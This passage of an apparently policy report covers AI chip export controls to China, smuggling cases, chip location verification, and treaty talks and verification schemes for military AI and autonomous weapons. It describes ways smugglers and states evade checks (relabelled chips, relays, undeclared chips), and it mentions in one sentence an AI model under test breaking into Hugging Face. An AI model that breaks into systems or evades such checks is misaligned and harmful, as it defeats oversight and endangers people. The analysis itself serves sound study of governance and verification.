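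Approval allows the chips to be shipped, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). A Commerce Department official told the House committee in July that deliveries had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said it stopped shipping H200s to China. The number delivered matters much more for Chinese computing power than the number approved, but nobody outside the companies and governments involved seems to know it.

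### Three smuggling cases

In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation into the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) describes how the network used front buyers, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a brand that didn't exist, and declared the chips as ordinary computer parts. Prosecutors charged two other men and allege that one helped stage sham inspections. On the day the department announced the operation, Trump announced his decision to allow H200 sales to China. H200s could therefore soon reach China legally as well as through smuggling, though BIS can choose the buyer and set conditions only when the sale is licensed.

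The second case is much larger but unproven. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China. Much of it allegedly consisted of servers with Nvidia chips. At $30,000 per chip, the whole sum would have bought about 83,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number that BIS approved for legal sale. But if very few of the approved chips arrived, smugglers may have delivered more chips than legal sellers did.

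Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how hard it was to tell smuggling from legal business. US authorities have been investigating for more than two years whether it illegally diverted chips to China. Yet it could legally buy chips for its data centres without a licence, and the law on renting them to Chinese customers was at best unclear. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations, but released a former executive after questioning because it didn't have enough evidence to bring charges. Nvidia says it stopped selling to the company in June 2025. BIS blacklisted Megaspeed and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries in November 2026, a step that requires less proof than a criminal conviction.

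### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can visit only a few data centres, and a sham inspection can fool them. A chip could instead prove its rough location by answering a signal quickly. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

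distance ≤ 200 km per ms × reply time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a landmark within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and equipment adds delays. The shortest distance from Singapore to China is about 2,000 km, and a signal needs at least 20 milliseconds to travel there and back through fibre. A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within 5 milliseconds therefore can't be in China.

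A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to forward the request to China, but the detour would take too long. Radio links can be faster than fibre-optic cable because signals travel about 300 km per millisecond in air, so a cautious inspector would assume that a chip with a 5-millisecond round trip could be up to 750 km away. Landmarks also have to be close enough to the chip for the check to distinguish neighbouring countries. A 500 km circle around Hanoi includes part of southern China, so a check there needs a shorter time limit or a second landmark.

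The system would be cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, that the software update would cost less than $1 million and the 100 to 500 landmarks about $25,000 a year each. The landmarks would cost about $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total, less than the price of 420 chips at $30,000 each.

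The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on chips, and in late November 2026 Reuters reported that Congress might include it in the annual defence act. The chip industry's main objection is that foreign customers may distrust and avoid chips that report their location. Chinese officials have already questioned whether Nvidia's products are secure. Industry groups also want a study of whether the checks are technically feasible before Congress makes them compulsory.

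Nvidia opposes compulsory checks but offers a software tool, Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, the company announced that new cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the tool, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. A small program on the customer's servers collects information about the chips and sends it to a cloud platform that Nvidia manages. The customer can use the results to show BIS where its chips are. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips.

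Fleet Intelligence can't track chips by satellite or switch them off remotely. It also can't find chips whose owners never install it, which includes most smuggled ones. Even an accurate location doesn't show who is using a chip. A server in Johor may be where its owner says it is while a customer in Shenzhen trains a model on it, so location checks can't replace the customer checks in the November rule.

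### Large drones and small parts

Controls on drones rely mainly on two informal agreements, neither legally binding. One is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which dates from 1987, has 35 members and covers missiles and drones. Members have promised to refuse most exports of systems that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km. They may decide case by case whether to export drones that fly as far with a smaller load.

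Turkey is a member of the MTCR, and its Bayraktar Akinci exceeds both figures. If the parts found in Sudan came from an Akinci, the MTCR did not keep the drone out of that war. Each government interprets the guidelines itself, and since 2020 the United States has treated many large, slow drones as if they were in the less strictly controlled group. Iran, which makes the long-range Shahed attack drones, has never joined.

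The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, has 42 members and covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its dual-use list includes drones that can fly out of the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for half an hour if they can also handle strong gusts. Small attack drones carrying explosives typically fly for 10 to 20 minutes, which is too short to meet either threshold. A separate military list covers drones specially designed for military use, however short their flights. An armed group can avoid both lists by importing motors, batteries, cameras and radios and assembling the drone itself.

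Governments can't easily set a threshold for those parts, because civilian products contain the same ones. Drone computers also fall far below the limit for AI chips. Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a module sold for robots and drones, performs about 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 800, one sixth of the 4,800 threshold in the main test.

Raising the price of such parts achieves little. If smuggling doubles the cost of a $50 camera, the cost of a $500 drone rises only to $550. China makes most small-drone parts but belongs to neither agreement. Russia belongs to both and can block changes because members decide by consensus. China introduced its own controls on some drones and parts in 2023, so it can slow this trade when it chooses to.

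The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that, despite sanctions by most rich countries, Russian imports of parts and equipment for weapons were only about 10% lower in the first ten months of 2023 than before the full-scale invasion. Blacklists of buyers also leave gaps. PolicyRisk reports that the United States has again suspended a rule that would have extended its blacklist to affiliates of listed companies.

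Specialised parts are easier to control because few companies make them. In October 2020 Canada suspended exports of targeting cameras that Turkey used on its Bayraktar TB2 drones. The cameras were difficult to replace at short notice, but the suspension led Turkey to start fitting the TB2 with a camera that the Turkish company Aselsan was already developing. There is now a similar debate about whether export controls on AI chips hold back the countries they target or help those countries' own chipmakers.

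### Whether chip controls slow military AI

Chips are clearly scarce in China. Chinese companies asked to buy 3.4 million in six months, and they also rent computing capacity abroad and apparently buy from smugglers. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. If a smuggled chip costs 50% more than a legal one, the same budget buys a third fewer chips.

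No public evidence shows that the shortage has delayed a particular Chinese weapon or command system. Much military AI needs little computing power. If ChatBIT's roughly 100,000 military records averaged 500 tokens each, fine-tuning the model on them once would take about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than three hours on a single H100. A program that recognises tanks in drone footage is usually smaller than ChatBIT.

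A country can also give its armed forces priority for scarce chips. If it has a million advanced chips and its armed forces need 10,000, they could still get all of them if export controls halved the national supply. Controls therefore affect military AI mostly by limiting the chips available to civilian companies, whose leading models an army might later adapt.

Chinese developers have kept up fairly well despite the controls. They make many of the best open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones. They might have been further ahead without the controls, and they may have made up part of the difference through distillation. The controls may have more effect on how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which test scores don't measure. That number would matter to an army that wanted thousands of agents searching for software flaws or sorting through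 intercepted messages.

### Substitutes, sellers and allies

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that keeping American chips out of China strengthens Chinese chip makers by protecting them from competition. He would rather have Chinese companies depend on American technology. Nvidia gains from the policy he favors. At $30,000 a chip, the 879,868 approved chips would be worth about $26 billion.

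The argument is still plausible, because companies that can't buy from Nvidia have more reason to buy from Huawei. In September 2025 Transformer reported efforts in China to triple production of AI chips the following year. But China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the American controls, and in 2025 its regulators told large companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips that the controls allowed. Even without the controls, the Chinese government would be unlikely to let its industry stay dependent on Nvidia for long.

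The effect of restricting chip exports depends largely on the controls that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan also place on chipmaking machines. If those controls keep Chinese factories from making enough good chips, refusing to sell finished ones causes a real shortage, but if the factories catch up anyway, it mostly gives the market to Huawei. Chinese chips were still well behind Nvidia's in quality and quantity in 2025, according to Transformer. That gap supports keeping controls on the best chips for now, but it is a weaker argument for restricting older chips that Chinese factories can nearly match.

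SIA (2024) warns that lost sales leave American companies with less money for research. It says China accounted for 35% of US chip sales in 2022. That figure includes all kinds of chips, most of which the AI controls don't affect, so it overstates what sellers could lose. A company with more orders than it can fill may lose almost nothing, because it can sell the same chips elsewhere.

The controls also hurt other countries. Malaysia's data centres may now lose their largest customers, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers that don't have special approval. The United States also needs these countries' help to inspect data centres and investigate smugglers. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in November 2026 that his country doesn't enforce American export controls but also doesn't want companies to use it to get around them. His government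 can cooperate on those terms as long as American chips are worth the paperwork. If data centres in the region switch to Huawei's chips, BIS will lose most of its influence over who rents their computing power.

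## International agreements on military AI

Under an international agreement, each member accepts limits on its own military AI, whereas export controls restrict only what other countries can buy. Governments have signed several statements of principle on military AI and have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, but they have not yet agreed on a treaty about either.

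### What an agreement could limit

Older arms agreements offer four models.

| Limit on | Existing example | Possible rule for AI | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class of weapon | The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons | No weapons that select people as targets | Only the software may distinguish a banned drone from a legal one |
| A use | The 1980 limits on dropping incendiary weapons on targets among civilians | No AI decision to launch nuclear weapons | Outsiders can't easily see how an army made a decision |
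| A transfer | The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 | No autonomous weapons for armed groups | Files and small parts are harder to stop than finished weapons |
| The pace of development | The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | No training runs above a certain size | The limit also hits civilian AI |

Suppose an army owns drones that use an AI model to recognise tanks. A ban on this class of weapon would make the army scrap them. A limit on use would let it keep the drones but send them only where there are few civilians, and a limit on transfers would stop it from passing them to a friendly militia. A limit on the computing power used to train models would hardly affect the army, because a model for recognising tanks needs little.

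The Arms Control Association (2026) reports that participants in UN talks on military AI in 2026 considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus, though many insisted that only humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### Prohibit some, regulate the rest

Most proposals for governing autonomous weapons have two tiers, with states prohibiting the most dangerous kinds and regulating the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law (the laws of war), sets out one version in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The CCW is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members can add a protocol for each kind of weapon they want to restrict.

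The ICRC's first tier covers weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the law requires, and all autonomous weapons that target people. A model may recognise a uniform and a rifle, but the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine would reliably spare them. It also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons. Its proposed ban covers any autonomous weapon triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, the same wording as in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines.

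The second tier would allow autonomous attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. These objects stay military however they are used, whereas a bus that was a lawful target while carrying troops in the morning may be full of civilians by the afternoon.

The ICRC has also long recommended limits on where and for how long such a weapon may operate. Suppose a drone's model finds 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. In a desert with ten tanks and ten civilian vehicles, it attacks on average nine tanks and 0.1 civilian vehicles. If the ten tanks are instead on a main road with 1,000 civilian vehicles, it attacks ten civilian vehicles on average. The drone's error rate is the same in both places, so a rule about the weapon alone can't allow the acceptable attack and prohibit the unacceptable one.

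Governments have adopted only part of this. The draft the ICRC commented on in August 2026 had no ban on targeting people and no longer limited targets to objects that are military by nature. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except for the few needed for training and developing countermeasures.

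### "Lethal", "identify" and "control"

The group of government experts that drafted these texts spent much of its three years, from 2024 to 2026, on definitions.

The group's mandate covers "lethal" autonomous weapons. A drone that hunts radars may kill the radar's crew or nobody at all, so a state could argue that it isn't lethal. In January 2026 the group's chair deleted the text that defined the word, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. On the group's last day in September he explained that the agreed definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A drone that can kill is therefore covered even if its maker sells it for destroying radars. It is less clear whether the mandate covers drones that would need only a software update to choose their own targets, as is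 true of many drones in Ukraine because of their guidance modules.

The experts also argued about which functions the definition should include. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* quotes a 2025 draft that covered systems able to "select and engage" a target without human intervention. The chair later restored a third function, changing the wording to "identify, select, and engage" (quoted in Sari, 2026). If a system must perform every function to fall under the definition, each added function makes the definition narrower. An army could have an officer identify "enemy tanks" as the target in advance, let the drone do the rest, and claim that the definition doesn't cover the drone because it didn't identify the target.

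The chair tried to close this gap in September. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular formation, such as the six tanks beside a certain bridge, they have chosen a "specific group of targets" themselves. If they tell the drone to attack any tank in the valley, the drone selects the targets, and the definition covers it.

Human control caused the deepest disagreement. Almost every state says it wants humans in control, but they disagree about what that means. Türkiye stated for the record that it doesn't read the text as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* shows that Russia wants each state to decide what form control takes. Under that approach, a state could count an officer switching the weapon on as human control.

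A stricter rule would require a person to check every target before the strike. American and Russian delegates removed a requirement of this kind during about 15 hours of editing the September text, according to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian report. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other deletions that the two countries and several more insisted on, including references to ethics, the design and development of weapons, and whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

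People can't always check every target. A ship's crew has 30 seconds to respond to a missile detected 9 km away and flying at 300 metres a second, and navies have let automatic guns handle such attacks for decades. Human approval can also become a formality. In the recent war against Iran, the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*. An officer approving them one at a time would have had at most 86 seconds for each. Planners may have checked many of those targets weeks earlier, but a rule that requires only a human signature wouldn't show whether they had.

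### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

In October 2026, 163 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). The vote took place in the First Committee, where all Assembly members discuss disarmament, and is not binding. The United States had supported a similar resolution in December 2024.

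The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of the year. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that the conference launch negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Estimates of how many others agreed vary by source and by what was counted. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted just over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Human Rights Watch put the number at 76 in September, including 70 voting members, more than half of the CCW's 128. According to press reports from the conference, about 100 states wanted binding rules.

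Russia led the resistance to a binding treaty and blocked the agenda on the first day. The United States didn't want one either, though diplomats told *The Guardian* that its delegates, unlike Russia's, were looking for a text that everyone could accept. Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also preferred a non-binding agreement. None of the six had voted against the October resolution, which suggests that such votes overstate support for a treaty. China was among the states that said they supported a new protocol or would accept one.

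The CCW decides by consensus, so any one member can block a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the wording changed over the week. The majority first proposed to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", then "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed.

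The conference agreed that the experts should "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. They may recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". Løvold, who works for an advocacy group that wants a treaty, thinks Russia and the United States got what they wanted, since either can veto binding rules again in 2028. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would settle nothing. The dispute over procedure also used up the time the conference needed for its regular review of how members apply existing rules.

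Unanimity among 128 states is very hard to reach. If each had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, there would be only a 28% chance that all of them accepted it. The CCW last banned a new kind of weapon, the blinding laser, in 1995. In 2003 its members also agreed on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions, so *The Guardian* is nearly right that the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years.

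States that want a treaty on autonomous weapons can write one elsewhere, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed an American proposal to spend five years agreeing a mandate, pointing out that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. But the states with the most weapons tend to stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Members can also leave when they feel threatened, as Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland did when they withdrew from the mine treaty after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A treaty without the main military powers could still make autonomous weapons harder to sell and more embarrassing to use, but it would not restrain the armies most likely to build them.

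### Summit pledges and US-China talks

Voluntary pledges face fewer obstacles because countries can make them without everyone else's consent. The REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) started in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul the next year, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action". At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a list of 20 principles, but the United States and China did not. The principles cover human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training.

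Britain, France, Germany and South Korea signed the principles in A Coruña nine months before they resisted a binding text in Geneva. The two positions are consistent, because the principles carry no penalty and most well-run armies would claim to follow them already. The principles may still be useful as a model for a country writing its first rules on military AI.

The United States and China have made more progress on nuclear weapons than on autonomous weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Outsiders cannot verify that either country is keeping this promise, but neither has much reason to break it, because a mistaken launch by a machine would also be a disaster for the country that owned it. The two countries have only held talks about autonomous weapons. The American delegation in Geneva said that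 Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control during their meetings that same week.

In September 2026 the United States also announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Axios reported. The July break-in at Hugging Face shows why one might be needed. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese ministry in the same way, China could easily mistake the break-in for an American operation. The United States could use the channel to explain quickly, but China would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

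### Arguments for and against limits

Supporters of new rules argue that it may be unclear who is responsible when a machine chooses the wrong target, because today's law places duties on states and people, not on machines. The officer who sent the drone, the soldier who set its search area and the company that trained the model could each blame the others. Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough, according to ThePrint. Existing law does forbid indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but a protocol could add limits that it lacks, such as how long a commander may let a drone search without supervision and what error rate is too high for a busy road.

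The military powers also expect autonomous weapons to bring faster responses to threats, fewer human errors and less danger to soldiers, according to the Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*. In September Russia told the CCW that it saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that the law tries to prevent. The argument about speed is strong, at least for defence against missiles. The argument about errors could be true, but no state has published results comparing autonomous weapons with soldiers under realistic conditions, and the September text no longer requires the predictability that such tests would measure.

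Türkiye also raised a commercial concern. It wanted a shared understanding that nothing in the text restricts research and industry or obliges anyone to share source code or training data. That protects Türkiye's drone makers and also limits what outsiders could learn about whether a weapon complies.

In July 2026 Dodge and Hochberg argued that AI arms control would be a mistake. People have long made similar arguments about other weapons. In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray described a paradox in which rivals who might fight each other most need arms control but can't achieve it for the same reason, while friendly states can achieve it but don't need it. The usual reply is that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop most kinds of nuclear tests in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. They were still bitter rivals, but both wanted less fallout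 and less risk.

Sceptics also expect some states to cheat while others keep their promises. Their best evidence is the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret programme to make such weapons. This applies to AI too, because software is at least as easy to hide as germs. However, the convention provided for no inspections. The United States had also given up its biological weapons in 1969 for its own reasons, so it lost little by joining the treaty even though the Soviet Union cheated. A limit on a weapon that an army badly wants would be much harder to maintain.

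Another objection is that civilian and military AI are so similar that any limit would damage civilian industry. This is a reasonable objection to limits on computing power or training runs, but a weak one to a ban on letting drones choose people as targets, because civilian uses such as delivery don't require that capability.

### When restraint fails

A simple game shows why two states may both build a weapon that both would rather do without. Each state either restrains itself or builds. In each cell of the table, the first number is how much state A values the outcome and the second is how much state B values it. At first, only how each state ranks the outcomes matters.

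| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A does better by building either way, and the same is true for B, so both build and get 2 each, although both could have had 3 by holding back. A promise to hold back doesn't change this on its own, because each side still does better by breaking it.

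Early detection can remove the incentive to cheat. Suppose B notices A's secret programme with probability q and quickly builds its own, so that both end up with 2. Cheating is then worth 4(1 − q) + 2q, or 4 − 2q, to A on average, which is less than 3 if q is more than one half. So detection doesn't have to be certain, but it has to come before A has gained a lasting advantage. With software, A might be able to turn a permitted system into a forbidden one in days.

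Restraint is also easier to achieve when each side gains less from building alone. Suppose this gain drops from 4 to 2.5, for example because B has good defences. A now prefers restraint if it expects restraint from B, and prefers building if it expects B to build. If A thinks B will choose restraint with probability p, restraint is worth 1 + 2p to A and building is worth 2 + 0.5p, so A chooses restraint when p is above two thirds. Mutual trust is then enough to sustain restraint, and talks, visits and incident channels can create that trust. The agreement on nuclear launch decisions probably fits this case, since neither side expects to gain by handing those decisions to a machine.

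Neither remedy works on a state that expects to win the race. If A thinks its own weapons will be better, and therefore values the outcome in which both states build at 3.5, it prefers the race to mutual restraint. Catching A building weapons doesn't help, because A never wanted the agreement. A would agree to restraint only if B offered something else, such as trade concessions, or if A became less confident. This may explain the October vote better than any difference in principle. A state with no prospect of building such weapons gives up nothing by banning them, while the leading military powers would give up an advantage they think they have or will soon have.

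The game leaves out third countries. If A and B both hold back while C builds, restraint is worth less than 3 to them, so an agreement between two powers may not be worth keeping unless others join.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of restraint without a treaty, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dared to start a nuclear war because the other could always strike back. They are concerned with AI far more capable than humans, rather than with drones, because such AI could give one state lasting dominance over the others.

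1. State A starts a project to build such an AI.
2. State B learns of it, through spies or satellite pictures of a huge new data centre.
3. B threatens to sabotage the project. It could start with hidden cyberattacks that spoil the training, and go on to open attacks on power stations or the data centre itself.
4. A expects the sabotage to work, so it slows down or agrees to limits.

Hendrycks and colleagues say the leading AI powers are already in this situation, since large data centres are easy to find and hard to defend. They recommend making it more stable, for example by stating clearly which provocations would lead to which attacks and by building data centres far from cities.

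The threat of sabotage has to be very credible to deter A. Suppose the project is worth 10 to A if it succeeds and costs 2 to attempt. If sabotage works with probability s, the project is worth 10(1 − s) − 2 on average, and A goes ahead unless s is above 0.8. B also has to act in time, so MAIM works only if B knows how close A is to success, and progress can come from a better training method, which satellites can't detect. Nuclear deterrence doesn't need this early warning because it threatens retaliation after an attack.

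The main objection to the proposal is that it relies on cyberattack to maintain stability. To keep its threat credible, each state would need constant access to the other's data centres, which it would seek by collecting unfixed software flaws, planting backdoors and recruiting insiders. Better protection would then look like a provocation. A laboratory working towards SL5, RAND's level of protection against the most capable states, would be making itself immune to sabotage, and its country's rivals might decide to strike before it finished. Access that lets a state spoil a rival's training run may also let it copy the model's weights, so a policy meant to prevent dominance could spread the capability.

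Sabotage is also easy to confuse with ordinary faults. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, the run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. A careful saboteur could make an attack look like one of these faults, and A wouldn't know that it had received a warning. A could also blame B for an ordinary failure and retaliate. If the data centre also served banks and hospitals, the attack would shut down their AI systems too.

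Defenders of MAIM can answer that states will spy on and sabotage one another's AI projects anyway, so agreed expectations are better than none. They can also say that a laboratory might protect itself against criminals while remaining vulnerable to the strongest states. This is hard to arrange because anyone else, including criminals, could find and exploit the same flaws that an intelligence agency uses. A treaty that let each side inspect the other's data centres would give the same early warning with much less risk, but it would require trust between the states, and MAIM is attractive because they lack that trust.

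### Armed groups

The UN human rights office warned before the November conference that unless states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly acquire them, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The ICRC cites the same danger as one reason for a ban.

The laws of war bind armed groups as well as states, but a group like Sudan's Rapid Support Forces won't take part in negotiations in Geneva and has little to fear from breaking a protocol. An agreement between states would therefore affect such groups mainly by restricting their suppliers. If fewer factories make a weapon, fewer copies can be diverted to armed groups. A ban on transfers would also give governments a reason to act against a state that passes weapons on, though the embargo on Darfur shows that enforcement depends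 heavily on their willingness to act.

Efforts to stop armed groups from using mines have a mixed record. Islamic State manufactured mines in large numbers from ordinary materials in Iraq, years after Iraq had joined the mine treaty. But more than 50 armed groups have signed pledges against anti-personnel mines with Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation that negotiates with them directly. Groups that want recognition as a future government have a reason to sign, but a protocol written for states would hardly affect groups that don't care about recognition and can build weapons from commercial parts and free software.

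MAIM offers even less against a militia that runs a downloaded model on eight rented chips, because the militia has no giant data centre to threaten and can restore a sabotaged copy from a backup in minutes. The REAIM principles apply only to the governments that signed them. The US-China channel could help if a criminal group used a leaked model to attack power grids or hospitals, because both governments would want a warning and neither would lose anything by passing one on.

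## Verifying that limits on military AI are kept

A state has little reason to break an agreement if its rivals would probably find out in time. For military AI, inspectors might have to check whether a drone chooses its own targets, or whether a state is training large models it promised not to train. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judged that states can't yet verify rules on computing in data centres but could after five years of serious effort. They rated verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same effort.

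### Looking inside a drone

An inspector can read an attack drone's software and confirm that it follows only targets a pilot has marked, but once the inspector leaves, the army can install a model that picks its own targets. Harack and colleagues call this the software update problem.

Inspecting the hardware helps only if the hardware rules out the forbidden behaviour. For example, a drone's computer might have no connection to the circuit that fires its missiles, so that firing requires a radio signal. A computer at the base could still send that signal without any human decision, but the drone would depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. This design doesn't work for a drone that explodes on impact, because it attacks by steering into the target.

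Chip makers could also try to build a chip that runs only one approved model and proves which model it has loaded. Harack and colleagues consider this speculative, and such a chip would prevent the frequent software updates that armies rely on.

Any close inspection also exposes secrets. An enemy that learns which frequencies a drone uses knows what to jam, and one that learns how the drone's model recognises vehicles can disguise them better. An army may therefore refuse inspections even if it is keeping to the agreed limits.

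### Sealed records of human orders

Instead of showing what a drone can do, an army could later prove what its officers ordered. Gubrud and Altmann proposed a version of this in 2013, which Harack and colleagues discuss. It could work like this:

1. At 14:01 an officer marks a lorry on the video and orders an attack. The control station saves the picture, the order, the time, the officer's identity and the drone's serial number.
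2. The station adds a long random number and computes a hash of the whole record.
3. It immediately sends the hash to a neutral body, which notes when it arrived. The hash doesn't reveal the record, and the random number stops an enemy from guessing the contents and checking the guess.
4. After the war, the army gives the record to neutral investigators, who recompute the hash and compare it with the one sent at 14:01.

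If the hashes match and the drone struck at 14:03, the army can't have invented the order afterwards. But the match doesn't prove that the officer looked at the picture, or even that a person rather than a program gave the order. The army could also operate other drones without keeping any records. Investigators who find a drone's wreckage can ask for the record for its serial number, but the army may claim that an enemy strike destroyed the record.

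Sending each hash immediately may also reveal to the enemy how many drones are in action. Harack and colleagues suggest sending them in daily or weekly bundles to avoid this. But a daily bundle proves only that the record existed by the end of the day, so the army could write the order after the strike. They also suggest that every device could transmit continuously, which would hide the number in action but give the enemy more signals to locate.

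### Shavit's proposal for large-scale training

Large-scale training is easier to check because it takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Many later designs build on Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, named after a language model from Google's DeepMind. His scheme has four main parts:

1. Governments track advanced chips from the factory, so they know who owns each one.
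2. Each chip regularly stores a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
3. Developers keep a record of every large training run, including the data, the code and copies of the weights at different stages.
4. Inspectors read the fingerprints on randomly chosen chips, ask for the training records that explain them, and rerun parts of the training to check the records.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes how inspectors would check a declared data centre. They would match each chip's identifier to the inventory, look for tampering, and compare the centre's electricity use with what its chips should need. If 10,000 chips and their cooling should use at most 10 megawatts (MW) and the centre uses 12, some chips may be missing from the inventory. But if the declared chips are often idle, the centre could run undeclared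 ones without exceeding 10 MW.

Inspectors could make some visits by video, telling staff where to point the camera. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes this for export controls, along with checking chips' locations by measuring signal delay. It argues that governments could test these methods in export controls before relying on them in a treaty.

### How many chips to check

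Suppose a state misuses 1% of its declared chips. A randomly chosen chip has a 99% chance of being innocent, so if inspectors check n chips, their chance of finding at least one misused chip is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

With 299 checks, this is 95%. The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips misused and hardly on the total number of chips, so 299 are enough for 100,000 chips or for ten million.

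| Share of chips misused | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Deterrence may require much less than a 95% chance of detection. In the game described earlier, cheating was no longer worthwhile once the chance of early detection exceeded one half. If 1% of chips are misused, 69 checks are enough to pass that threshold.

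However, as the world's stock of chips grows, a training run of a given size uses a smaller share of it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that identified companies own 15.7 million advanced AI chips. A forbidden run on 10,000 of those would use 0.06% of them, and inspectors would need about 4,700 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. The formula also assumes that every check on a misused chip reveals the misuse. If only half do, the 299 checks become 598.

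### Chips that nobody declared

Now suppose the state declares a million chips and hides another 10,000 in an unlisted building. It is again misusing about 1% of its chips, but inspectors can't find the hidden ones by checking 299 declared chips, or even all million, because they choose only from the declared list. The formula applies only to chips on that list.

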